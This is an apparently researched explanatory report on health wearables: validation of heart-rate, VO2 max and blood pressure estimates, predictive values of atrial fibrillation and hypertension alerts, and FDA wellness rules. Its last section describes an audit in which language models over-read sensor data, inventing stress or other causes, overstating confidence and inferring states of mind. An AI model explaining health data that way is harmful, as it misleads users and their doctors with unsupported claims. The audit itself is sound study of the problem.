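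Heart-rate variability is the variation in time between heartbeats. It tends to fall under physical stress, and many recovery scores rely on it. It is harder to measure than heart rate because an error of a few hundredths of a second matters. Optical sensors add error because they detect the pulse when it reaches the wrist or finger, and the delay after each heartbeat varies.

Dial, Hollander and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of nocturnal resting heart rate and heart rate variability*, compared five devices with an ECG chest strap over 536 nights. The four devices they could compare for resting heart rate measured it accurately, with average errors between 1.7% and 3%. Errors for heart rate variability were 6% and 7% for two generations of Oura ring, 8% for Whoop, 11% for Garmin and 16% for Polar. All 536 nights came from only 13 healthy people.

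The makers also define resting heart rate and heart rate variability differently, so two devices could each follow their own definition perfectly and still show different numbers for the same sleeper. Garmin's resting heart rate is the lowest half-hour average in 24 hours. Polar averages the first four hours of sleep, and Whoop gives extra weight to the last period of deep sleep. The researchers recalculated the reference for Polar's four hours, but Whoop doesn't publish its weighting, so they had to compare its heart rate variability figure with a reference for the whole night. Part of Whoop's measured error may therefore come from the difference in hours.

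### The 13% underestimate of fitness

The "cardio fitness" number on an Apple Watch estimates maximal oxygen uptake, or VO2 max, which is the most oxygen a person can use during exercise, in millilitres per kilogram of body weight per minute. In the reference test, a person runs on a steepening treadmill until they can't go on, while a machine analyses their breath. The watch doesn't measure a maximal effort, so it extrapolates from heart rate and speed on outdoor walks and runs, along with details such as age and weight.

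The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* reports that independent researchers have found the watch's VO2 max estimates to run low "by an average of 13%", but doesn't name a study. The source is probably *Investigating the accuracy of Apple Watch VO2 max measurements* (Lambe, O'Grady and colleagues, 2025). The study tested 30 people in Dublin, of whom 28 reached a true maximum, and found a mean absolute percentage error of 13.3%. That figure includes both overestimates and underestimates. On average, the estimates were 6.1 below the true mean of 49.4, or about 12% too low.

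The two statistics differ by only one point, but they mean different things. Describing the readings as "low by 13%" wrongly implies that adding 13% would correct them. The limits of agreement ran from about 18 too low to 6 too high, so adding 13% would make some people's numbers worse.

Lambe, Schumann and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of VO2 max Estimates From Apple Watch Series 10*, repeated the test with a newer watch and 35 people and got almost identical results. The watch's VO2 max estimates were 6.3 too low on average, with a mean absolute percentage error of 13.2%. It put only five people in the correct fitness band for their age and sex, and 18 at least two bands away. Errors this large could change a doctor's view of someone's risk, since an increase of 3.5 in VO2 max goes with an 11% lower risk of death.

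According to *Assessing the Accuracy of Smartwatch-Based Estimation of Maximum Oxygen Uptake*, Apple reported average errors of 1.2 and 1.4 in its own validation, while the outside test of 19 people with a Series 7 watch found an average underestimate of 4.5. But Apple's standard deviations of 4.4 and 4.7 imply that individual errors still spread about 9 either side of the average, compared with about 12 in the Dublin studies.

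The choice of participants may explain much of the disagreement over bias. Most of the Dublin volunteers were very fit, and the watch seems to be least accurate for fit people. Among the ten less fit participants in the 2026 study, the average underestimate was only 2.4. The Series 7 study also found smaller errors in unfit people, though the watch tended to overestimate their fitness. The 13% figure is therefore a poor guide to the watch's error for a sedentary 60-year-old patient. Apple's paper can't resolve the disagreement because it doesn't break down its results by demographic group, as Yfantidou, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) point out in *(Un)fair devices*.

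### Blood pressure without a cuff

An ordinary blood pressure monitor squeezes the artery with a cuff. Cuffless watches estimate pressure from the pulse wave, often from the time it takes to reach the wrist. Higher pressure stiffens the artery wall, which makes the wave travel faster. But arteries differ from person to person, so the user usually has to calibrate the watch with a cuff, and the watch then estimates changes from that reading.

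Lepley and colleagues report that some studies found small average errors in blood pressure estimates, but that in one group of intensive-care patients only 50% to 85% of estimates fell within 5 millimetres of mercury of the true value. A 2025 American Heart Association statement concluded that no cuffless technology had shown adequate accuracy for clinical use, although the US regulator had cleared one wrist device that July for home use with daily calibration.

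Calibration makes the accuracy of cuffless blood pressure devices hard to judge. A resting person's blood pressure often stays close to the morning's cuff reading, so a watch that repeated that reading all day could do well in a test on people sitting quietly. It would miss the rise during exercise and the fall during sleep, which are the main reasons to want continuous measurement. *Wearable, cuffless, and portable devices for blood pressure monitoring (2015–2025)* reviewed 33 primary studies of cuffless devices and found no common calibration method. Some used a cuff, others used age, sex, weight or height, and some didn't describe their method. A model can produce a plausible blood pressure from someone's age and weight without using any pulse signal.

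### Sensors in the room

Cameras and radar units estimate breathing and pulse from a distance, and a fair test compares them with a breathing belt and an ECG on the same person. Breathing is easier to measure because it moves the chest several millimetres, while a heartbeat moves it less than one. Turning over in bed can therefore mask the heartbeat, and a second person in the room adds another source of chest movement. Results from one volunteer lying still therefore don't carry over to a hospital bedroom at night.

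A well-designed system shows no reading when the signal is poor. Its published error then covers only the readings it showed, so a buyer also needs to know how often it showed none. Bed sensors also leave gaps. *Exploring the feasibility of modeling next-day fatigue and sleepiness* describes a validation in 28 patients, most of them with Parkinson's disease or rheumatoid arthritis, in which polysomnography produced 56 nights of data and the bed sensor produced 44.

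Few people will wear electrodes to bed for weeks, so home tests can rarely use them to check a device's accuracy. *Comparing wearable and nearable devices for sleep monitoring* compares a wrist device with a bedside radar in people's homes. This is closer to normal use, but it can't show which device is right if the two disagree about when someone fell asleep.

Fall detection has the widest gap between accuracy in the laboratory and accuracy in daily life. Real falls are rare and seldom recorded, so developers often rely on staged ones, in which healthy volunteers drop onto a mat. The volunteers know they are about to fall and usually go down fast, then lie still. A frail person may slide off the bed, slump slowly against a wall or grab a chair on the way down. A detector tuned to a sudden drop followed by stillness can catch nearly every staged fall but miss these slower or interrupted falls.

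False alarms also look rarer in a laboratory, where volunteers perform a short list of ordinary movements. Suppose a detector mistakes one in every thousand acts of sitting or lying down for a fall, which would be an excellent test result. Someone who sits or lies down 50 times a day would set off about 18 false alarms a year, but might fall only once or twice. In a convincing trial, researchers would leave the sensors for months in the homes of people at risk of falling and check every alarm, as well as every fall that staff or family found by other means.

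### Skin tone and body size

Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs green light, so darker skin reflects less of the green light from an optical pulse sensor. Researchers disagree about whether this makes heart rate readings less accurate in practice.

Bent, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating sources of inaccuracy in wearable optical heart rate sensors*, tested six wearables on 53 people and found no significant difference in accuracy between skin tones, but did find differences between devices when people moved. Colvonen (2021), in *Response To*, objected that earlier studies had found larger errors on darker skin, especially during exercise. He and other critics blamed the small sample and the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by how it reacts to the sun. Bent, Enache and colleagues (2021), in *Reply*, answered that they had chosen the sample size to test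 this question, but accepted that visual scales of skin tone are imperfect.

Newer hardware may explain part of the conflict. *The Importance of Data Quality Control in Using Fitbit Device Data* notes that a study which found larger errors on darker skin used watches from 2014 to 2016, while the study that found no link used devices from 2014 to 2018. Because these periods overlap, newer hardware can't explain all of the conflict. More recent work measures pigment with an instrument instead of judging it by eye, but the samples remain small. Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*, had 28 participants, ten of them Black.

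Movement probably affects the accuracy of heart rate readings from recent watches more than skin tone does, but the studies are too small to rule out a real disadvantage for people with the darkest skin during exercise. Other validation studies often can't be used to check for this. For example, the two Dublin studies of Apple Watch fitness estimates included nobody with either of the two darkest skin types. The evidence of harm is stronger for blood oxygen sensors, which use red and infrared light and can overestimate oxygen in people with darker skin. Yfantidou and colleagues describe how these overestimates delayed recognition of dangerously low oxygen in Black and Hispanic patients during the Covid-19 pandemic.

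Body size affects the watch's signal because body fat and wrist size can change how light passes through the tissue and how well the watch sits against the skin. The effect on heart rate accuracy varies between devices, but Lepley and colleagues report that calorie estimates are significantly worse for people who are overweight or obese. Many calorie and fitness formulas use the weight the user entered, so someone who has lost ten kilos without updating the app will get estimates based on their old weight. Participants in validation studies tend to be lean. The Dublin volunteers and the Korean weightlifters had an average body mass index of about 24, and the sleep study of healthy adults excluded anyone at 30 or above.

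### When a new watch changes the trend

People often defend wearables by saying that trends matter more than single readings. This works as long as the error stays the same. For example, a watch that always reads five beats per minute too low will still show when the wearer's heart rate rises.

There is some evidence that wearables track changes in a person's resting heart rate from night to night. Dial and colleagues calculated how far each night's reading was from that person's own average, then compared the devices with an ECG strap. Agreement ranged from about 0.87 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The evidence is thinner for fitness estimates. Lepley and colleagues write that wearables follow changes in VO2 max reasonably well, but Lambe and colleagues knew of no independent test of whether the Apple Watch gives consistent results over time.

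Switching to a new device can distort a long-term trend even if both the old and new devices are fairly accurate. The journalist in The Philadelphia Inquirer plotted ten years of his resting heart rate and saw big swings whenever he got a new Apple Watch. This is one man's data, and his health or habits may have changed too, but the timing suggests that the watches measured differently. Apple told him that it keeps improving the measurements, which makes new readings harder to compare with older ones.

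A software update can also shift readings on the same device. Apple changed its method for estimating VO2 max in 2021, and an owner who looked only at the graph could have mistaken any resulting jump for a change in fitness. Wearing the old and new devices together for a couple of weeks would reveal a shift caused by new hardware. That won't work for an update that replaces the old formula, so a long-term record needs to include the device model and software version with each reading.

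Validation studies lag behind these changes. The weightlifting study, published in September 2026, tested an Apple Watch Series 8, although Apple had unveiled the Series 11 a year earlier.

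## What a health alert is worth, and who checks it

An alert turns a measurement into a yes or a no, so the watch either warns its wearer of a possible problem or shows nothing. As with fall detectors, most alerts about a disease can be false even if the device rarely makes a mistake.

### Why an accurate watch can give mostly false alerts

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition who get an alert, and specificity is the share of people without it who don't. Researchers measure both by checking the device against a reference standard. Someone who gets an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, the share of people given an alert who have the condition. It depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, which is how common the condition is among the people wearing the device.

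Suppose 10,000 people wear a watch with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 2% of them have the condition. The watch alerts 180 of the 200 people who have it. It also alerts 5% of the other 9,800, which is 490 people. If 20% of the wearers had the condition, the same watch would give very different results:

| Among 10,000 wearers | 2% have the condition | 20% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
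| True alerts | 180 | 1,800 |
| False alerts | 490 | 400 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 27% | 82% |
| People with the condition who get no alert | 20 | 200 |
| Chance of having the condition after no alert | 0.2% | 2.6% |

The positive predictive value is sensitivity × prevalence, divided by the sum of sensitivity × prevalence and (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

When a condition is rare, raising specificity increases the share of alerts that are right far more than raising sensitivity does. In the 2% group, if a watch caught every case, only 29% of its alerts would be right. Raising specificity to 99.5% instead would cut false alerts from 490 to 49, and 79% of alerts would be right.

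A predictive value from one group therefore doesn't carry over to another. In *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation*, a meta-analysis of 26 studies, the patients had a median age of about 66, and 11% had atrial fibrillation. The people who joined three large studies with their own watches were much younger, with average ages from 35 to 47, and far fewer of them would have had the condition.

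### Irregular pulse alerts

In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of beating in rhythm. Clots can form there and cause a stroke. Anticoagulant drugs can lower that risk by making blood less likely to clot, but they also make bleeding more likely. The condition often comes and goes without symptoms, so a short ECG at a clinic can easily miss it.

A watch can check much more often, but its optical sensor detects uneven gaps between pulses, not the heart's electrical signal. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Wearable devices in atrial fibrillation* that harmless extra beats can produce much the same pattern as atrial fibrillation, so a doctor needs an ECG to confirm the diagnosis.

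The Apple Heart Study, published in 2019, monitored 419,297 people for about four months. The watch alerted 2,161 of them, or 0.52%, and the researchers offered these people an ECG patch to wear for up to a week. Of the 450 who returned a usable recording, 34% had atrial fibrillation.

People often quote a much higher figure from the same study, a positive predictive value of 84%. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* takes it to mean that 84% of all notifications were correct, but the figure covers only alerts that arrived while someone was already wearing the patch. These people had all had an earlier alert, so atrial fibrillation was much more common among them than among ordinary wearers. The 34% is probably too low, because an episode can end before the patch arrives in the post and not return that week. The true value for a first alert probably lies between the two, but this is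 uncertain because nearly four in five of the people alerted never returned a usable patch.

Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues (2025), in *What’s the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?*, describe how the software kept alerts so rare. It analysed one minute of pulse data every two hours, and every 15 minutes once it found an irregular rhythm. It sent an alert only when five out of six samples were irregular. Only about one wearer in 200 received an alert over those four months, so specificity was at least about 99.5%, even if every alert was false. Such a strict rule means the watch misses short episodes. Even continuous atrial fibrillation would have to last about an hour and a quarter to set off an alert. The watch also generally skips samples when the wearer is moving or the strap is loose.

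The lack of an alert doesn't show that someone's heart rhythm is normal. The large studies couldn't measure how many cases the watches missed, because only people with alerts were sent patches. Some evidence comes from people in a Fitbit study who had already had one alert. Among those whose patches then detected atrial fibrillation, only 67.6% had another alert at the time. Johnson and colleagues conclude that, on current evidence, nobody should use a smartwatch to rule out atrial fibrillation.

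A better test compares the watch with a monitor that records continuously. Uhe (2026), in *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration*, discusses a pilot trial in stroke patients who already had a heart monitor under the skin. Sixty of them received either an Apple Watch or a PulseOn device. Both devices were better at detecting long episodes of atrial fibrillation than short ones. Patients wore their device for longer if they charged it less often, and it detected more of their episodes. It is unclear whether the missed episodes matter. Uhe suggests that longer episodes may be the clinically important ones, but Johnson and colleagues cite studies linking short ones to strokes in high-risk patients.

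### High blood pressure alerts

In September 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared an Apple Watch feature that looks for signs of high blood pressure, or hypertension. It doesn't show a blood pressure reading. *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* (Lin, 2026) reports that the software analyses optical pulse data from the wearer's waking hours over 30 days and sends an alert if it finds signs of possible hypertension. The alert includes advice to take readings with a home monitor for a week and consult a doctor.

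Apple tested its smartwatch hypertension notifications on more than 2,000 people. Houston Methodist's *Smartwatch Hypertension Notifications* gives the reference standard as 15 to 30 days of home blood pressure monitoring. The feature missed 59% of people with hypertension (sensitivity 41.2%) and wrongly alerted about 8% of people without it (specificity 92.3%).

University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* (2026) describes an analysis that applied these figures to a national survey of US adults. The researchers included only people who could use the feature, meaning those aged 22 or over who were not pregnant and did not know of any high blood pressure. They estimated each group's chance of having hypertension:

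| Group | Before any result | After an alert | With no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |

HealthDay's *Apple Watch May Not Identify All Individuals With Undiagnosed Hypertension* reports that, among all eligible adults, 69.1% of those who get an alert would have hypertension (the positive predictive value), and 79% of those who don't get one would be free of it. These figures imply that about 295 in every 1,000 eligible adults have hypertension without knowing it. The watch would alert about 121 of them and miss 174. It would also alert about 54 people who don't have hypertension.

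An alert is therefore strong evidence of hypertension, especially for older people, and anyone who gets one should check it with a cuff. Not getting an alert is weak evidence of normal blood pressure, since a 65-year-old who wears the watch for a month without one still has about a one in three chance of hypertension. The researchers worry that such people will feel reassured and skip their usual blood pressure check, which US guidelines recommend every year from the age of 40. Their analysis combined test results with survey data and didn't follow any wearers, so it can't show how many would skip the check.

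The analysis also used the same sensitivity and specificity for everyone, so all the differences in the table come from how common hypertension is in each group. The real differences could be larger or smaller if the sensor works better on some people than on others. Severity probably matters too. The test counted anyone at or above 130/80 as having hypertension, and a watch may well be better at detecting it in someone with a systolic pressure of 170 than in someone at 132.

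Apple could have raised the feature's 41% sensitivity only by accepting more false alerts or building a better detector. The feature reaches people who have no regular doctor and might otherwise go years without a blood pressure reading. Finding about two in five cases is an improvement for them, provided they don't treat the feature as a substitute for a cuff.

### What people and doctors do with an alert

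Many people don't follow up on their alerts. *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after "Possible AF" alerts* puts the follow-up rate at 57% in the Apple Heart Study, 35.3% in the Fitbit study and 61.8% in a similar study by Huawei. These people had volunteered for research that offered them further tests, so ordinary buyers may well follow up less often.

Alerts also worry people. Pastapur, Pescatore and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals and home blood pressure*, studied people who had received an Apple Watch and a home blood pressure monitor and then reported an irregular heartbeat alert. Of the 76 people the team assessed, 32 said the alert had made them anxious, and six of those described the anxiety as moderate rather than mild. Doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation in five of the 76, and medical records over the next three years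 showed only one more case. These results are weak evidence about the accuracy of watches, because most of the alerts came from the blood pressure monitor and only one participant clearly had an alert from the watch alone. The finding about anxiety may apply better to watches, since the message is similar whichever device sends it. But the team didn't test whether the anxiety faded once people got their results.

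The extra work falls on health services. Johnson and colleagues calculate that if everyone who received an irregular pulse alert wore an ECG patch for a week, the world's roughly 560 million smartwatches would lead to 31 million days of recordings. Someone has to analyse those recordings, and clinics have a limited number of patches.

About a third of the people who returned a patch after an alert in the Apple and Fitbit studies had atrial fibrillation, compared with 9% to 10% of patients in general who wear a monitor for a week. But Johnson and colleagues argue that other patients would benefit more from monitoring. In the Apple study, the people found to have atrial fibrillation were 59 on average, and many would have had too low a risk of stroke for anticoagulants to help them. Patients who have already had a stroke have much more to gain from a diagnosis, yet clinics often monitor them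 for less than the recommended three days because of cost and limited access.

Software could do some of the reading. In an earlier study led by Johnson, an AI model that analysed ECG recordings was 14 times less likely than technicians to miss an arrhythmia, but it raised more false alarms: 12 per 1,000 days of recording, compared with 5 for technicians. If those rates held for a week-long patch, about 8% of people would get a false positive from the model and 3% from a technician. Johnson and colleagues favour using AI alone to read the recordings of high-risk patients with alerts. A doctor would still have to check the recordings the model flagged, but not the many normal ones.

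Doctors differ in how much they trust data from wearables. *Wearables in Wales* surveyed 25 hospital consultants in November 2022. Eleven had diagnosed atrial fibrillation from a patient's wearable alone, and nearly all of those had then prescribed anticoagulants or changed the patient's medicines without further tests. In *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026*, Boxall (2026) describes offering his breathing rate, heart-rate variability and blood oxygen readings to doctors, nurses and a paramedic, all of whom told him that wearables weren't very reliable. The type of data may explain some of the difference. Many watches can record a simple ECG, which a cardiologist can read and judge, whereas heart-rate variability is presented as an already calculated number.

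People with wearables may also get more treatment. *Association of Wearable Device Use With Pulse Rate and Health Care Use* compared wearable users with similar non-users among 16,320 patients who already had atrial fibrillation. Over 90 days, the users received more health care, especially ablations, which scar small areas of heart tissue to block faulty signals. Their pulse rates were about the same as those of non-users. Patients who buy a watch may already be keener on treatment, which could explain some of the difference in care. The extra care was also not necessarily wasted, since an ablation could relieve symptoms without changing the average pulse rate.

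### Do alerts lead to better health?

EQUAL, a Dutch randomised trial, gives good evidence that a watch can find more atrial fibrillation than standard care in people aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke. In *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (2026), van Steijn, Blommestijn and colleagues describe dividing 437 such people into two groups. One group received standard care. The other wore an Apple Watch for six months and recorded an ECG whenever they had symptoms or an alert, and trained nurses reviewed the recordings within 24 hours. Doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 21 people with a watch (9.6%) and five without (2.3%), or one extra diagnosis for every 14 people screened.

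TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* adds that more than half of the cases in the watch group had no symptoms. It also shows why the nurses mattered, since only 20 of the 37 people with at least one watch ECG initially labelled as atrial fibrillation turned out to have it. That is a positive predictive value of 54%, even among people with a median age of 75.

Everyone with a diagnosis started anticoagulants. The watch group made slightly fewer emergency visits, but chance could explain the difference. Each group had two major cardiovascular events, including one stroke in the watch group. The trial was far too small to show whether screening prevents strokes.

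It might seem obvious that finding more atrial fibrillation will prevent strokes, but the treatment has to do more good than harm in the people whom screening finds. Someone whose heart loses its rhythm for a few minutes a month may have less to gain from anticoagulants than someone who is always in atrial fibrillation, and both face the risk of bleeding. Larger trials with other devices have produced mixed results:

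- In Sweden's STROKESTOP trial, people aged 75 or 76 recorded a handheld ECG twice a day for two weeks. Johnson and colleagues report that the invitation to screening reduced a combined count of strokes, other clots, serious bleeding and deaths.
- A trial of ECG patches, which the European Society of Cardiology (2024) reported, found 52% more cases but no significant fall in hospital admissions for stroke. The pandemic ended it early, so it couldn't settle the question.
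- In another patch trial, 2.7% of people who received a patch had a stroke, compared with 2.5% of those who did not, according to the American College of Cardiology's *AMALFI* (2025). In more than half of the cases that the patches found, the heart was out of rhythm for only a small part of the time.

The American College of Cardiology's *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (2025) suggests that screening people aged 65 to 74 may offer a better balance between stroke prevention and bleeding than screening everyone over 75. Heartline, a US trial with more than 34,000 participants, aimed to test whether a programme using the Apple Watch improves outcomes as well as diagnosis, and its investigators planned to present results in March 2026. Uhe said in November 2026 that no data yet showed that closer monitoring prevents another stroke in people who have already had one.

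Hypertension alerts can improve health more directly, because doctors have long known that lowering high blood pressure prevents strokes and heart attacks. It is still unclear how people will respond to the feature. It will help if people who get alerts have their blood pressure measured and treated, but it could do harm if enough people who don't get alerts stop having theirs checked.

### Wellness feature or medical device?

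Apple needed FDA clearance because its feature is meant to detect signs of a disease, which makes it a medical device under US law. Clearance means the FDA has reviewed the maker's evidence, but a cleared feature may still miss most cases or fail to improve anyone's health.

A wellness feature is one that a company offers for general health information and that regulators don't treat as a medical device. Boxall describes one from Google, Blood Pressure Trends, which gives a monthly report and may warn the wearer of high blood pressure. Google states in the small print that the feature is for general wellness, not diagnosis. It may look much like Apple's feature to a customer, but the FDA has not cleared Google's.

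The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) traces the legal line between wellness products and medical devices to a 2016 law. Under that law, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease is not a medical device. For some other low-risk wellness products, the FDA uses "enforcement discretion", meaning it chooses not to enforce the rules for medical devices.

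In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, over a feature that estimated blood pressure. WHOOP considered it a wellness feature. According to the law firm Covington, the FDA's position at the time was that a product that estimates blood pressure is a medical device, whatever its maker calls it, because blood pressure is so closely tied to conditions such as hypertension.

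Less than six months later, the FDA changed its mind. Its guidance of January 6, 2026 allows wellness products to estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen, blood glucose and heart-rate variability with sensors that don't pierce the skin. The FDA had already accepted some blood oxygen products as wellness, so the biggest change concerned blood pressure. The main conditions are that the product must not:

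- claim to diagnose, screen for, monitor or treat a disease
- claim to replace a cleared device or to match its accuracy
- prompt any specific medical action
- show values that look like clinical ones unless the maker has validated them

A glucose estimate can qualify if the maker offers it as nutritional information and warns people with diabetes or prediabetes not to use it. A sensor with tiny needles can't qualify, even if the needles barely enter the skin. The product may suggest that seeing a health professional could help when a reading is outside the usual range, but it can't name a disease, call the reading abnormal or send continuing alerts to manage an illness.

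There is a reasonable case for this approach. The older policy left companies unsure which measurements they could offer, and it treated blood oxygen and blood pressure differently for no obvious reason. Many people want to see how their body responds to exercise or sleep, and a company that makes no medical claim can now give them an estimate without device clearance. The validation requirement should also keep some of the worst products off the market.

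But the FDA's 2025 argument is still persuasive. A person who sees 150/95 on their wrist will think about hypertension whether or not the app mentions it, and a person who sees 118/76 may decide not to check with a cuff. A disclaimer doesn't make either reading more accurate. The rules can even stop a product from giving useful advice. Apple's cleared feature can name hypertension and tell the wearer to take home readings for a week, while a wellness product has to stay vague. Covington also points out the awkwardness of requiring a company to validate clinical-looking values but not letting it advertise them as clinically accurate.

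Buyers also lose information. Researchers could calculate what Apple's alerts are worth because the alerts' sensitivity and specificity were public. Covington's list of conditions for wellness products doesn't include publishing such figures, and without them nobody outside the manufacturer can work out how many alerts are false or how many cases the product misses.

The EU and the UK draw a similar line, based mainly on the maker's stated purpose. The EU's Medical Device Regulation excludes software for lifestyle and well-being. Software that provides information for diagnosing a disease counts as a medical device, and an independent organisation usually has to assess it before sale. Careful wording can therefore keep a product outside the medical rules in Europe too. A UK Parliament research note, which Boxall quotes, warns that consumer devices outside those rules may face less scrutiny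 over safety, security and health inequity.

The FDA's guidance also doesn't specifically address AI. A watch maker that wants its watch to count as a wellness product can't put the word "hypertension" next to a blood pressure estimate, but the wearer can send the same number to a chatbot and ask what it means. Covington thinks AI tools that use wellness data might also count as wellness products if they meet the other conditions, but the Congressional Research Service notes that developers and consumers can't always tell whether a tool does.

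## Over-reading: explanations that go beyond the data

Over-reading means drawing a conclusion about a person's health or life that the sensor data does not support. For example, someone who slept badly can ask a health assistant why and will usually get a reason, even though the watch recorded little more than movement and a pulse. A bad answer often contains other faults too, which need different remedies.

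Suppose a man's watch shows five hours of sleep instead of his usual seven, and he asks an assistant about it. The assistant is over-reading if it tells him that stress at work kept him awake when it has only his sleep and step data. Other errors are also possible. If he really slept for six and a half hours, the watch's figure is a measurement error. If the assistant mentions a late run that he never took and that isn't in his data, it has invented a fact, which AI researchers call a hallucination. If it rates the night "fair" and then "poor" when he asks again, its answers are inconsistent.

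He may have been worrying about work. The explanation would then be true only by luck, because the assistant could have blamed stress for identical numbers from a man whose neighbours were having a party. Over-reading is also hard for the user to catch. He knows whether he went for a run, but he often won't know why he slept badly, so he may accept a reason that sounds right and repeat it to his doctor.

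### An audit of 14,922 explanations

*Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, a May 2026 audit by Shanshan Zhu and four colleagues, measured how often language models give explanations that go beyond the data, which the researchers call "epistemic overreach". They took 829 unusual days from three datasets on US students, with 229 from StudentLife and 300 each from GLOBEM and College Experience. On each day, a student's activity, sleep or self-reported mood was well below that student's recent level. The models had to explain each day using data from that day and the two before it.

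The researchers prepared each day's data at three levels of evidence. The lowest contained activity, sleep and any mood reports. The middle level added signs of social contact and phone use, such as conversations, calls and screen time. The highest added wider context, which was the student's classes and assignment deadlines for StudentLife, and location and the university calendar for the other two datasets.

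The study also used two prompts. The open prompt asked what may have contributed to the unusual day. The bounded prompt told the model to use only the listed evidence, propose no cause that it couldn't trace to that evidence, treat missing data as missing, hedge when the evidence was weak, and separate observations from interpretations. Three small models, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) and GPT-5 nano, answered every version. Multiplying 829 days by three levels, two prompts and three models gives 14,922 explanations.

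A different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then checked each explanation against 16 yes-or-no items, using only the evidence that the first model had seen. The epistemic overreach score is the share of items it marked "yes":

score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₆) / 16

Each x is 1 if the explanation commits that fault and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better.

### Scoring one explanation

In an invented example, a student who usually sleeps seven and a half hours slept only five the night before an assignment was due. Her step count was normal, and she didn't fill in her mood report. A model gives this explanation: "You slept two and a half hours less than usual, probably because stress about your assignment made it hard to fall asleep."

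| Group | Faults on the checklist | Marked "yes" here |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | Names an unsupported cause; treats a coincidence as a cause; adds a mechanism that the data can't show | All three |
| Missing context | Ignores a relevant gap; treats a gap as normal behaviour; assumes circumstances not in the data | Ignores a relevant gap (the mood report) |
| Confidence | Presents speculation as likely or certain; fails to hedge; draws a broad conclusion from a few days | Presents speculation as likely |
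| Timing | Puts events in the wrong order; shifts evidence to the wrong time; makes a later event cause an earlier one; gives an impossible sequence of cause and effect | None |
| Diagnosis | Infers a condition; infers a state of mind; makes the day sound like a serious problem | Infers a state of mind |

That makes six items out of 16, or 0.375. A stricter judge might count "probably" as too weak a hedge and make it seven.

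This version should score zero: "You slept five hours, two and a half fewer than usual. An assignment was due the next day. You didn't report your mood, and the data doesn't show why you slept less." Even if the student did lie awake worrying, the first version would still score 0.375, because the checklist measures whether the data supports an explanation, not whether the explanation is true.

### What the audit found

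These are the average scores, with the open prompt first and the bounded prompt second:

| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | College Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three models | 0.168 → 0.098 | 0.139 → 0.083 | 0.142 → 0.090 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.214 → 0.080 | 0.207 → 0.080 | 0.200 → 0.082 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.170 → 0.148 | 0.155 → 0.127 | 0.137 → 0.128 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.121 → 0.066 | 0.054 → 0.042 | 0.090 → 0.060 |

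A score of 0.15 means the judge marked between two and three faults per explanation on average. The scores look low partly because the models almost never made the four timing errors and seldom mishandled missing context. Nearly all the faults came from the nine items on causes, confidence and diagnosis, and with the open prompt the judge marked faults on at least a quarter of those items.

Unsupported causes were the biggest problem. With the open prompt, the judge flagged 39% of the items on causes for StudentLife, 30% for GLOBEM and 33% for College Experience. Overconfidence was next at 23% to 26%, followed by unsupported diagnoses at 17% to 22%. The models usually described the unusual day correctly but then added a reason for it, such as stress, fatigue or social withdrawal.

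The bounded prompt cut the average score by 37% to 42%, but its effect varied between models. GPT-5 nano's scores fell by about 60%, and Qwen's by only 6% to 18%. The prompt reduced unsupported causes and diagnoses more reliably than it reduced overconfidence. It also didn't stop models from speculating after a disclaimer. In one case, a student had slept for nearly 14 hours and hardly moved. Llama's answer described the reason for the low activity as uncertain but then suggested reasons, and the judge marked five faults.

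### Does more context help?

Google promises customers that its health coach becomes more "tailored and powerful" as they share more context. The audit gives only partial support for the expectation that more context also reduces over-reading by leaving the model less to guess. With the open prompt, average scores fell from 0.164 at the lowest level of evidence to 0.125 at the highest for GLOBEM, and from 0.165 to 0.102 for College Experience, but barely changed for StudentLife, from 0.170 to 0.168.

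The improvements came only from Llama and Qwen. GPT-5 nano scored between 0.19 and 0.22 at every level in every dataset. Llama's score for GLOBEM fell from 0.123 to 0.016, perhaps because such a small model mostly repeated the longer list of figures instead of explaining it.

The kind of context may matter more than the amount. StudentLife was the only dataset that included students' own deadlines, and a model can attribute a bad night to a deadline even if nothing shows that the student was worried about it. The researchers conclude that the risk of over-reading is highest when the data is detailed enough to suggest an explanation but not to establish it. The scores are consistent with this, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

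People may prefer answers that draw on more context. *Query-Conditioned Graph Retrieval for Contextualized LLM Reasoning in Personalized Wearable Data* (Lu, Abbasian and Rahmani, 2026) describes a system that selects related measurements and background health knowledge before a model answers. An AI judge compared the system's answers with those of two simpler methods on more than 10,000 questions and ranked the system's first about 70% of the time. Three students with medical backgrounds also ranked its answers highest on average, though they often disagreed with one another. But the team didn't check whether the answers were factually correct, and an answer that connects someone's sleep, exercise and mood may seem more insightful partly because it claims more.

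### How much weight the audit can bear

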